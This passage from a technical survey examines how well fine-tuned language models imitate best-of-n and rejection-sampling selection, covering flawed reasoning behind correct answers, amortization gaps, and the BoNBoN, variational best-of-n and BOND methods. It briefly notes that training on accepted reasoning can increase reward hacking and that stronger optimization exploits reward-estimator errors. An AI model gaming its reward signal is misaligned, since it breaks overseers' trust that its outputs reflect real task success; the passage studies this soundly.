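Using a reward model as the selector removed much of the problem. When a reward model also picked the final solution at test time, the reasoning error was 12.4% for the policy trained on answer-checked samples and 5.5% for the policy trained on samples chosen by a reward model. Although the reward model had learned only from final answers, its judgments agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network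 than computing the answer, and caution that this may not hold outside mathematics.

The problem persists in newer models. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using Claude as the judge, and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. They also give a simple model of how this happens. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of valid reasoning and $\epsilon$ the probability that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the acceptance rate is $\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$, and the flawed share of the accepted samples is

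$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\epsilon = 5\%$, this share is about 1% on a problem that the policy reasons through correctly 80% of the time, and 31% if it does so 10% of the time. Accepted samples are therefore least trustworthy on hard problems, where difficulty-aware sampling collects more of them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer does not guarantee correct steps, but they do not pursue the point.

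Ye and colleagues use a process reward model to score each step of the correct responses, then discard the lower-scoring half. This removed 65.88% of the flawed responses. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter helps, but about a third of the flawed responses remain.

These flaws matter because the next-token loss raises the probability of every step in an accepted text. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, tested this by inserting steps that usually lead to wrong answers into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated them, and often produced more such steps. Readers can see bad arithmetic in the text, but training on accepted reasoning can also increase reward hacking even when every outcome was achieved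 honestly.

### Lucky outcomes

In a random environment, a bad choice can succeed by luck. Suppose a safe action always pays 6, while a gamble pays 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. The base policy picks each half of the time, and the selector sees only the payoff. If the selector accepts payoffs of 5 or more, one-sixth of the accepted samples are gambles. If it accepts only payoffs above 6, all of the accepted samples are gambles.

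Best-of-n selects the gamble more often as $n$ grows. Each candidate has a 10% chance of being a winning gamble, so the probability that at least one of eight candidates is a winner is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, and the selector then prefers it to any safe action. With 32 candidates, the probability rises to 97%. A policy trained on these samples would nearly always gamble, although the safe action yields three times as much on average. The losing gambles are needed to estimate the odds, but the selector rejects them.

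A selector can guard against luck by judging each action on its average result over many trials. The tree search for Hex did something similar by averaging over simulated games. A single unit-test run or customer rating gives no such average.

### Why accepted samples cannot identify the selector

The selector affects fine-tuning only through the samples it accepts. Two selectors that accept the same samples therefore produce the same trained policy, apart from randomness in training, even if they would judge other outputs differently. For example, a selector that checks only final answers and one that checks every step will accept the same samples from any batch in which all the correct answers rest on sound reasoning, so no one could tell from the training set which selector was used.

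Even unlimited accepted samples and exact knowledge of the base policy $\pi_0$ would not fully determine how often a selector accepts each output. If it accepts output $y$ for prompt $x$ with probability $a(x,y)$, the selected distribution is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)$. Dividing this distribution by $\pi_0$ recovers $a$ for every output the base policy can produce, but only up to a constant factor for each prompt. For example, a lenient selector that accepts two answers 100% and 50% of the time produces the same distribution as a strict one that accepts them 10% and 5% of the time. Recovering the factor would require a count of the rejected attempts.

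Even a complete list of the selector's verdicts would not show the reasons for them, just as different goals can fit the same training data. Real training sets are also finite, so they can miss answers the selector would accept. If the base policy gives an answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear among 100 candidates. Its absence from the accepted set is therefore weak evidence that the selector would reject it.

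### Whether more samples or weights restore what is missing

Developers can try to make up for these gaps by collecting many accepted samples per prompt or by keeping the selector's scores as weights. Setlur and colleagues tested the first approach. They held the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of accepted solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, all generated by a model already fine-tuned on those problems. At best, the extra solutions helped as much as doubling the number of problems. With still more solutions, errors stopped falling, and on GSM8K they rose. The researchers attribute this to flawed steps that the answer check missed. In the model from Ye and colleagues, drawing more samples from the same policy does not change the share that are flawed.

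If the selector only passes or fails samples and the failures are left out, every accepted sample has the same weight, so weighting adds nothing. Zhu and colleagues included the failures with a weight of −1 and reduced the weight of correct attempts to 0.1. Their model solved 76.6% of MATH problems in one attempt, matching the best of any method they tested, and 96.7% in 256 attempts, so it kept nearly all of the base model's variety.

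Setlur and colleagues studied an objective that weights each step of a solution in proportion to $\exp(A/\beta)$, where the advantage $A$ is the change in the probability of eventual success when the model adds that step. Steps that improve the chances therefore count for more. To find the bad steps, they had the model finish wrong solutions several times from each intermediate point and checked the answers. They then trained on pairs of a correct solution and a wrong one cut off at its worst step, and proved that an idealised version of this procedure is equivalent to the weighted objective. The procedure matched ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as much data. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones gave no improvement over the starting policy, so having the rejected samples was not enough without knowing where they went wrong.

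A developer who has only the accepted samples cannot reproduce the step weights, because they came from new completions and new answer checks. RAFT++ trained only on accepted answers, but it also kept using the selector, which judged new answers from the updated policy in every iteration. Its near-tie with GRPO is therefore better evidence about how well repeated selection works than about training once on a fixed set of accepted samples.

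## The amortization gap

Even unlimited accepted samples would not make a policy an exact copy of the selected distribution. Best-of-n compares candidates for each prompt separately, while a trained policy has to handle every prompt with one set of weights. Machine-learning researchers had already studied this tradeoff in statistical inference, where one network replaced many separate optimizations, and found ways to measure the resulting loss of accuracy.

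### One network in place of many optimizations

A latent-variable model explains each observation $x$, such as an image, by a hidden variable $z$, such as a list of 50 numbers from which a network generates the image. Inference goes in the opposite direction, from an image to the posterior $p(z \mid x)$, the distribution over hidden values that could have produced it. When $z$ can take only a few values, we can compute the posterior exactly with Bayes's rule. With a continuous $z$ and a deep network, this calculation is usually intractable, as Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) explain in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*.

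Variational inference approximates the posterior by searching a convenient family of distributions, often Gaussians, for the member $q$ closest to it. Classical versions repeat this search for every observation. Amortized inference instead trains one network, the encoder, to output $q$ for any observation in a single pass, which spreads the computation used in training over all later uses. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder together with the network that generates the images.

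Both approaches try to raise the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathcal{L}[q] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z \mid x)\big] = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big),$$

which reaches $\log p(x)$ only if $q$ equals the posterior. The shortfall is the inference gap. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split it into two parts. If $q^*$ is the best member of the family for a particular $x$, the approximation gap and the amortization gap are

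$$\Delta_{\text{approx}} = \log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*], \qquad \Delta_{\text{amort}} = \mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q],$$

and they add up to the inference gap.

The approximation gap equals $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)$ and remains even if $q$ is optimized separately for each input. The amortization gap equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)$ and arises because the encoder outputs $q$ instead of $q^*$.

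### Measurements on images

Cremer and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and a version of CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) that keeps one bit per colour channel. To find $q^*$, they optimised the approximation separately for each image, without the encoder, until the bound stopped improving. This was slow, so they used only 1,000 training images from each of the first two sets and 100 from CIFAR-10. They estimated $\log p(x)$ by intensive sampling. Using simulated data, they put the error of this estimate within 0.1 nats for the first two sets and within 1 nat for CIFAR-10. This error affects only the approximation gap, because $\log p(x)$ cancels out of the amortization gap.

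| Images | Family | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Amortization gap with a larger encoder (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | – |

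On MNIST the two gaps were about equal. On CIFAR-10 the amortization gap was 72% of the total with the Gaussian family and 96% with the flexible one. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many binary values as an MNIST image, but its amortization gap was 28 times as large with the Gaussian family, so size alone does not explain the increase.

The larger encoder, with 500 units per hidden layer instead of 200, reduced the amortization gap by 17% to 47%. The total gap sometimes fell by less. For Fashion-MNIST with Gaussian approximations, it fell only from 7.28 to 6.74 nats, because the generator trained alongside the larger encoder had posteriors that Gaussians fit less well.

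Cremer and colleagues also kept one trained MNIST generator fixed and fitted encoders with no hidden layers to it. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with Gaussians and 12.86 with a flexible family, while the approximation gap fell only from 1.91 to 0.43. The flexible family's extra parameters, which all images shared, mostly helped the weak encoder choose better distributions. Researchers may therefore credit a richer family of distributions for an improvement that came from a smaller amortization gap.

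### Fitting the training inputs too closely

All the figures in the table come from training images. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) argue in *Amortized Inference Regularization* that an overly expressive encoder does worse on new images. They restrict the encoder so that similar images get similar answers, in one version by adding noise to its input. The ideal encoder's answer for an image is then roughly a weighted average of the best answers for nearby training images.

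On test images, a version with noise reduced the inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on Caltech 101 Silhouettes, a set of object outlines. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters, the gap grew slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. The generator assigned a higher probability to the test images in all three sets. These sets are so small that overfitting is likely, so the results are weaker evidence about training with plentiful data.

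The two papers' findings conflict less than their recommendations do. Cremer and colleagues also found that encoders overfit more than generators, and on held-out clothing images a larger encoder did worse than a smaller one with a flexible variational family. A larger encoder can therefore shrink the gap on its training images but widen it on others.

Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, called the error on new inputs the amortized inference generalization gap. To measure it, they trained a VAE on MNIST and then refitted only its encoder to the test images. The original encoder's test results got worse as training went on, while the refitted encoder's barely changed, so most of the overfitting came from the encoder. To reduce this overfitting, they train the encoder partly on images the generator produces. The counterpart for a policy would be training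 on more prompts, since more answers to the same prompts would not supply new inputs.

### The same decomposition for policies

For a policy the input is a prompt, the shared network is the policy itself, and the per-prompt optimum is the selected distribution $\pi^\star$. Let $\pi_x$ be the closest distribution to $\pi^\star$ that the network could produce if its weights had to serve prompt $x$ alone. The forward KL then splits in the same way:

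$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_x)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_x)}_{\text{amortization}}.$$

A large language model tuned to a single prompt can probably come close to any distribution a selector produces for that prompt. The approximation gap should then be small, so most of the error should come from the amortization gap.

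Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty matches the VAE even more closely. Dai and Du rewrite its objective for one prompt as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_0) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^\star),$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the ideal policy for that penalty and $Z(x)$ is its normalising constant. The penalised reward takes the place of the lower bound and $\beta \log Z(x)$ that of $\log p(x)$.

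Two prompts and one parameter are enough to produce an amortization gap. Suppose that each prompt allows a short or a long answer, and that the selected distribution gives the short one with probability 0.9 on the first prompt and 0.3 on the second. The policy's only parameter, $\theta$, is the probability of a short answer on either prompt. Apart from a constant, the average forward KL is

$$-\,0.6 \log \theta - 0.4 \log (1-\theta),$$

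which is lowest at $\theta = 0.6$. The divergence is then 0.226 nats on the first prompt and 0.184 on the second, or 0.205 on average. The approximation gap is zero, because $\theta = 0.9$ would match the first prompt exactly and $\theta = 0.3$ the second. The whole 0.205 nats is amortization gap.

When pass rates differ, the compromise favors the prompt with the higher rate. If 80% of attempts pass on the first prompt and 20% on the second, the pooled accepted samples weight the prompts four to one, and the best $\theta$ moves to 0.78. The divergence falls to 0.05 nats on the first prompt and rises to 0.52 on the second.

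A second parameter would remove the gap in this example, so the gap comes from a lack of capacity, but only in the function from prompts to distributions. A policy that could only give each answer half the time would lack capacity in the distributions themselves. Tuning it to each prompt would change nothing, so its amortization gap would be zero and its approximation gap would average 0.225 nats.

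Finite samples add a further error, which sharing can reduce. With only two accepted answers per prompt, separate parameters assign zero probability to one kind of answer on at least one prompt 92% of the time, which makes the forward KL infinite. The shared parameter, fitted to all four answers, does so 8% of the time. With 100 answers per prompt, separate parameters typically come within about 0.005 nats of the target, while the shared one stays near 0.205. Shu and colleagues rely on the same reduction in finite-sample error when they restrict the encoder.

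Imperfect optimization also adds error, and researchers differ on whether to count it as part of the amortization gap. Cremer and colleagues measured encoders as they were after training, so their gap includes this error. Shu and colleagues define the gap using the best possible encoder of the same kind, which excludes it.

A language model has to learn much more than two numbers. For a selector that accepts or rejects, let $V(y_{\le t})$ be the probability that the base policy, continuing from the first $t$ tokens of an answer, ends with an accepted one. A formula from Dai and Du then gives the selected distribution one token at a time:

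$$\pi^\star(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose a half-written solution has a 20% chance of passing, and only two tokens can come next. The base policy picks the first 20% of the time, which raises the chance of passing to 60%, and the second 80% of the time, which lowers it to 10%. The selected distribution picks the first token 60% of the time and the second 40%. Best-of-n gets this shift by finishing the attempts and checking them, while the policy has to produce it from the unfinished text, on every prompt, in one pass per token.

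### Gaps that no network can close

Margossian and Blei (2023) point out in *Amortized Variational Inference* that an encoder can match the results of optimizing for each input separately only if some function maps each input to its best answer. If two identical inputs have different best answers, no network can give both, however large it is. Where such a function exists, the network does not have to grow with the number of inputs. In one of their examples, three numbers are enough to give the best approximation for every observation in a data set of any size.

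A fixed base policy and a fixed selector define one selected distribution per prompt, so a function from prompts to selected distributions exists. The difficulty returns if the selector's choices depend on something the policy never receives, such as which of two raters judged the answer. *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting error the conditioning gap. It shows that under reverse KL, which VAEs use, the best shared distribution is a normalised product of the separate targets. Under forward KL, it is their average.

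For targets of 0.9 and 0.3, the product rule gives a short answer with probability 0.66 instead of 0.6. The difference is much larger when one rater accepts only short answers and the other only long ones. Forward KL then leads to an even mix of the two. Under reverse KL, every policy has an infinite divergence from at least one rater's target, because any answer it gives is one that a rater never accepts.

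### Measurements in reinforcement learning

The amortization gap can be measured directly when a policy's output for each situation is just a few numbers. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) measured it for simulated robots. The policy network takes the robot's state and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian over actions. Two Q-networks act as the selector by estimating how much reward an action will eventually bring.

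The gap was estimated by running 100 gradient steps on the mean and spread at each of 100 states, starting from the policy's output. The resulting improvement in the objective (estimated reward plus a bonus for varied actions) is the amortization gap, and it was small compared with the objective. When the robots ran with 50 extra gradient steps at each state, their actual reward did not noticeably change.

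The gap mattered more during training. Marino and colleagues built a policy network that receives the gradient of the objective and revises its output five times before acting. It matched or beat the ordinary network in every environment, and more revisions during training generally led to better results. They attribute this partly to exploration, since a better-optimised policy tries actions with high estimated rewards, and the outcomes can then correct the estimates.

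Five more revisions at test time, however, slightly lowered the reward on two of the robots. The extra optimization probably exploited errors in the Q-networks, which tend to overestimate rewards. Marino and colleagues also had to make the reward estimates more pessimistic during training to keep the stronger optimizer stable. Closing the amortization gap brings a policy closer to its selector's choices, which improves its behaviour only where the selector is right.

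These measurements probably understate the gap, because a gradient search that starts from the policy's own output can miss a better solution farther away. They are also a poor guide to the size of the gap in language models, where the output is a distribution over whole texts.

### Language models as amortized samplers

Several recent papers describe language models in these terms. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a model learns to write prompts using written critiques and a store of past successes, then writes them without either aid. The paper calls this policy amortization. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) extends amortization from single inputs to whole tasks. Its network infers from a data set how to solve the underlying task.

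Other work uses amortization to find better training samples. *RAVR* (2025) shows a model the reference answer, has it propose reasoning, and uses that reasoning to teach the model to reason from the question alone. *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (2025) adds a learned sampler of intermediate steps to a loop of sampling, selecting and retraining. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, but only from 82.2% to 82.4% on MGSM, a set of school math problems in several languages. The sampler seems to help most where ordinary sampling rarely finds a valid solution.

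*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the optimum on decision problems. After training on 3,200 tasks, the model fell short of the optimum by 3% on five-step problems and by 15% on problems with 10 or 15 steps. With fewer training tasks, the shortfall at 15 steps was about 30%. This suggests that much of the larger shortfall came from too little training data, although a shortfall in performance cannot be divided into approximation and amortization gaps.

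Developers can also correct an amortized answer when they use it. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained one network to do inference for many different statistical models. It was competitive with separate optimization at a much lower cost per problem, and importance sampling, which reweights the network's samples, could improve it further. Dai and Du give the corresponding weight for a policy's output:

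$$\omega(x,y) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

If the policy matches its target exactly, every output for a given prompt has the same weight, $Z(x)$. The spread of the weights therefore tests how closely the policy matches its target, although it can miss good answers that the policy never produces. The correction also requires running the selector at the time of use, so distillation saves less computation.

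### Where the analogy breaks down

The values in the VAE table are a poor guide to the gap in a policy. They measure reverse KL, while rejection sampling fine-tuning minimises forward KL. An encoder also starts from random weights, whereas a policy usually starts as the base policy, whose forward KL from best-of-4 is at most 0.64 nats. An error of 0.205 nats would be negligible for a CIFAR-10 image, but it would be about a third of the most that training on best-of-4 samples could remove.

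Encoder training can also evaluate $p(x,z)$ for any $z$, while fine-tuning on accepted samples has only the samples. This kind of fine-tuning is closest to the sleep phase of the wake-sleep algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues describe. In that phase, the generator draws a hidden value and an image, and the encoder learns to predict the hidden value from the image. This also minimises forward KL. In their MNIST test, it did better on new images than ordinary VAE training because the generator kept producing fresh images to train on. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of prompts has no comparable source of new inputs.

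Learning from samples can still be worthwhile. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) considers teaching a model probabilistic judgments either by computing the correct distribution for each question or by drawing single outcomes from the program that defines it. Single outcomes are noisier but take so much less compute that they can provide hundreds of times as many examples. The fine-tuned models did best on familiar scenarios but also clearly beat the base model on new scenarios and in new domains.

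In a VAE, the target posterior can also move towards the encoder's approximation. Cremer and colleagues found that a generator learns posteriors that suit the chosen variational family, and that generators with more layers do this better. In a single round of selection, the base policy and the selector stay fixed, so only the distilled policy can adapt.

Network size also means something different. A model with billions of weights can probably memorise the accepted answers to a few thousand prompts, so a small error on those prompts would say little about the prompts that users send. For an accept-or-reject selector with acceptance rate $w(x)$, a developer can estimate the forward KL on any prompt by averaging

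$$\log \pi_0(y \mid x) - \log w(x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

over newly accepted answers. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on one training prompt would give an estimate of the approximation gap there, and the shared policy's extra error on the same prompt would be the amortization gap, including any imperfect training. Only a further increase on prompts left out of training would be generalization error. A single measured distance from best-of-n does not separate the three.

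## How close trained language models come to best-of-n

In 2024 three groups trained language models to imitate best-of-n and compared the results with best-of-n. The methods were BoNBoN, from Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch; variational best-of-n, from Amini and colleagues; and BOND, from Sessa and colleagues. Only the BOND experiments measured the distance from the trained policy to the best-of-n distribution. The other two measured the policy's reward-model scores and its distance from the base policy, which are weaker evidence of how closely it matches best-of-n.

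| Method | Task | Base policy | Selector | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoNBoN | Dialogue; summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia-2.8B | DeBERTa reward model | 8 |
| Variational best-of-n | Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | Sentiment classifier | 1 to 512 |
| Variational best-of-n | Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia-2.8B | Reward model with 2.8 billion parameters | 100 |
| BOND | Summaries of news articles (XSum) | T5 | T5 model that checks whether the article supports the summary | 4, 8 and 16 |
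| BOND | Conversation | Gemma 2B and 7B | Large reward model | 2, repeated |

### Supervised training on the winners

The obvious method is rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the policy on the best of $n$ candidates. With unlimited samples, its loss is lowest when the policy equals best-of-n. All three groups tried it, and it did worse than their own methods. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch saw only a marginal improvement over the base policy. Amini and colleagues made 32 runs on film reviews, with $n$ from 10 to 600, and found that the policy moved too far from the base policy for the reward it gained. In the BOND experiments, the version trained only on forward KL produced lower-ranked summaries than the other versions.

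A likely reason is that the selector has little influence on each training text compared with everything else that shaped its wording. The forward KL between best-of-8 and the base policy is at most 1.20 nats. A 50-token summary with one nat of randomness per token contains 50 nats, nearly all of them unrelated to the selector. If the base policy trained on its own unselected samples, the updates would cancel out on average. Choosing the best of eight shifts the average update slightly toward better text, but each update still mostly reinforces the accidental wording of one sample. With few samples, the shift is hard to detect, and with many passes over the same samples, the policy moves toward their wording.

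Forward KL adds to the problem because it tends to spread probability too widely, including onto outputs that best-of-n would almost never return.

### BoNBoN: the best against the worst

BoNBoN uses the worst of the $n$ candidates as well as the best. Both answer the same prompt and come from the same policy, so much of what they have in common cancels when they are compared, and the difference between them is more informative about the selector.

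The method needs to know how much more likely the best candidate should become relative to the worst. In the continuous case, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at quantile $Q$ by $nQ^{n-1}$. The average of $\log Q$ is $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ candidates and $-(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$ for the worst. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by $n-1$ gives the average change in the log-probability gap between the two:

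$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}.$$

For $n = 8$, the target change in the gap is 18.2 nats. The contrastive loss is the squared difference between this target and the policy's actual change in the gap on each pair.

A policy trained only on the contrastive loss can reduce that loss by lowering the probability of both candidates, as long as it lowers the worse one's more. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tends to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the supervised loss on the best candidate. The weights are 0.005 for the supervised loss and 0.995 for the contrastive loss, which makes the two terms contribute about equally.

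Gui and colleagues present best-of-n as the optimum of both loss terms, but it matches the contrastive term's target gap only on average. The gap varies from pair to pair, and the loss pulls every pair toward the same number. For $n = 2$, an exact copy of best-of-n has an average contrastive loss of 1, while a policy that weights each output by $\exp(2Q)$ has a loss of only 1/3. That policy wins 65.7% of comparisons with the base policy, nearly as many as best-of-2 with 66.7%, but it returns outputs from the worst 1% about 30 times as often. The supervised term pulls the policy back toward best-of-n, so the combined optimum lies between the two.

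Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on human-preferred responses to get the base policy, then drew eight completions per prompt. The training sets contained 106,754 dialogues and 92,831 summarization examples. They used an off-the-shelf reward model both as the selector and to measure win rate. This is appropriate in a test of copying, though it would be a weakness in a test of quality.

On dialogue, BoNBoN reached a win rate of around 85%, which best-of-n would reach at an $n$ between 5 and 6. Best-of-8 wins at most 88.9%. Models trained with DPO and with IPO, a related method for learning from pairs, could also reach about 85%, but unlike BoNBoN they did not resemble best-of-8. Their responses were then nearly twice as long on average, while best-of-8 hardly changed the length. In one example, a user asks for a list of dirty words. The BoNBoN model declines in one short sentence.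 The IPO model writes two long sentences, which include speculation about how the user might feel, and adds a short closing line.

Amini and colleagues got much weaker results from BoNBoN on film reviews, where it rarely offered the best trade-off between reward and distance from the base policy. One difference is that their runs used $n$ up to 512. The required gap grows quickly with $n$ and reaches about 3,500 nats at $n = 512$. The probability of a short review cannot sensibly change that much, so the squared loss may push the policy in the wrong direction at large $n$.

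### Variational best-of-n: reverse KL through estimated ranks

Variational best-of-n minimizes the reverse KL divergence. The policy generates outputs, and training rewards each according to how probable it would be under best-of-n. Amini and colleagues also derive a simpler objective that bounds the exact one and worked about equally well:

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log F^-(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

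where $F^-(y)$ is the probability that a draw from the base policy scores strictly lower than $y$. They optimize the policy with PPO, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Because $F^-(y)$ is unknown, Amini and colleagues estimate it once, before training, by drawing $M$ outputs from the base policy for each prompt and counting how many score lower than $y$. The number $n$ then appears only as a multiplier, so imitating best-of-512 requires no more samples than imitating best-of-2.

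To choose $M$, they compared the estimated score distribution at each sample size with the one from 600 samples, on 5,000 prompts. A statistical test found a difference on 6.14% of prompts with 5 samples, 1.14% with 100, 0.06% with 200 and none with 250. The rate at 5 samples is low mostly because a test can detect little with so few samples. The precision the method needs also depends on $n$, because the objective multiplies every error in $\log F^-$ by $n-1$. With 200 samples and $n = 100$, the standard error for an output at the 99th percentile is about 0.7 nats, so the estimated target could easily make that output twice or half as likely as it should be. Sessa and colleagues cite this sensitivity as one reason for avoiding large $n$.

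Training with rough estimates can still produce a good policy. In a test at $n = 10$, preparation with 32 samples per prompt took 10 minutes on one A100 GPU, and the resulting rewards and win rates were competitive with those from larger samples.

On film reviews, Amini and colleagues trained with many settings of each method and kept the runs that no other trained policy beat on both win rate and divergence from the base policy. Half of these runs came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from PPO and BoNBoN. With average reward in place of win rate, the shares were 50% for variational best-of-n, 33% for PPO, 10% for DPO and 7% for BoNBoN. Best-of-n did better than all of them. Amini and colleagues calculated its curve from formulas for win rate and divergence and did not measure it. The divergence formula gives an upper bound, so the true lead may be larger.

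The summarization experiment is a stronger test because it used a different reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, to evaluate the summaries. Amini and colleagues trained only on posts from two Reddit forums about relationships, then took half of the test posts from those forums and half from others. They sampled from each policy at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds.

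Best-of-100 had the highest win rate and average reward at every temperature, both on the kinds of forum posts used in training and on posts from unfamiliar forums. Variational best-of-n came closest. It clearly beat PPO at the two lower temperatures and had a similar win rate at the two higher ones. The trained policies already fell short of best-of-n on the kinds of posts used in training, and they mostly did no worse on the unfamiliar forums, so a failure to generalize doesn't explain the gap.

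Part of the gap may come from training toward a weaker target than the best-of-100 used in the comparison. The paper lists a KL penalty of 0.05 for both variational best-of-n and PPO. By its conversion, $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, that penalty corresponds to best-of-21. If training used that penalty, even a policy that matched its target perfectly would have fallen short of best-of-100.

Amini and colleagues also print summaries of one post, in which a woman worries that she and her boyfriend are stuck in a rut. At a temperature of 0.5, the evaluating reward model scored the base policy's summary at 3.08, PPO's at 4.59, variational best-of-n's at 6.79 and best-of-n's at 9.18. Variational best-of-n, the distilled policy, thus covered 61% of the distance from the base policy to best-of-n. One example is not enough for an estimate. At a temperature of 0.25, the base policy's summary of the same post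 scored 5.83, which is 2.75 points higher without any training.

### BOND: both directions at once

Sessa and colleagues combine the two divergences in a weighted sum, a generalized form of the Jeffreys divergence:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^{(n)}).$$

The first term is supervised training on best-of-n samples. The second is reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the estimated quantile as the reward. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives plain supervised training, and $\alpha = 1$ gives nearly the same objective as variational best-of-n.

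Using best-of-8 as the target, they compared $\alpha = 0$, 0.5 and 1 on XSum, estimating quantiles from 16 samples per prompt during training. Every 500 steps they measured both divergences from best-of-8, using 32 samples. The equal mixture kept both divergences low, whereas training on only one left the other higher. The mixture also raised the quantiles of the summaries about as much as pure reverse KL did, while pure forward KL lagged. The same pattern appeared with best-of-4 and best-of-16.

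Sessa and colleagues plot the divergences without giving values, so the curves show the order of the three versions but not how close the best one came to best-of-n. The starting distances can be calculated from the formulas. In the continuous case, the base policy has a forward KL of 1.20 nats from best-of-8 and a reverse KL of $(n-1) - \log n$, or 4.92 nats. The reverse figure is larger because the base policy often produces outputs that best-of-8 makes extremely rare. If 0.3 nats remained in each direction, training would have removed 75% of the forward distance and 94% of the reverse distance.

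The measurements also contain error. With 32 samples, the standard error of the estimated log-probability of a median summary under best-of-8 is about 1.2 nats, as large as the forward distance at the start. Averaging over many summaries removes most of this noise, but not the small bias that comes from taking the logarithm of an estimate.

Imitating best-of-$n$ directly for a large $n$ would require many samples for the forward term, so Sessa and colleagues also train in repeated steps, using the fact that best-of-$n$ applied to best-of-$n$ is best-of-$n^2$. The policy first imitates best-of-2 of an anchor, which starts as the base policy. The anchor then moves to the new policy, and the process repeats. Ten exact steps of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. On XSum, with the anchor moving every 1,000 steps, repeated BOND with $n = 2$ or 4 kept improving after ordinary BOND with $n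 = 4$, 8 or 16 had leveled off. At a given distance from the base policy, it reached about the same quantiles as ordinary BOND.

The identity holds only if each copy is exact. If every step achieved the equivalent of best-of-1.8 instead of best-of-2, ten steps would give best-of-357 instead of best-of-1024. Reward could still rise smoothly, so the smooth rise does not show that the policy follows the intended sequence of targets.

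The practical version, J-BOND, makes a further approximation. For each prompt, it draws one output from the policy and two from the anchor. The supervised term trains on the better anchor output. For the other term, the policy's output receives a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor outputs, and 0 otherwise. Sessa and colleagues chose $-\log 16$ so that an output of median quality receives, on average, the logarithm of its quantile, $-\log 2$. Such an output scores below both anchor outputs a quarter of the time, and a quarter of $-\log 16$ is $-\log 2$.

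Elsewhere the reward is only approximate, and it is least accurate for the worst outputs. The exact reward, $\log Q$, falls without limit as quality drops, while this reward never goes below $-2.77$. If the reverse term acted alone, its ideal policy would produce an output at the first percentile about six times as often as best-of-2 does. That policy would win 67.6% of comparisons with the anchor, slightly more than the 66.7% of best-of-2, even though it would copy best-of-2 poorly on the worst outputs, where best-of-n offers the most protection.

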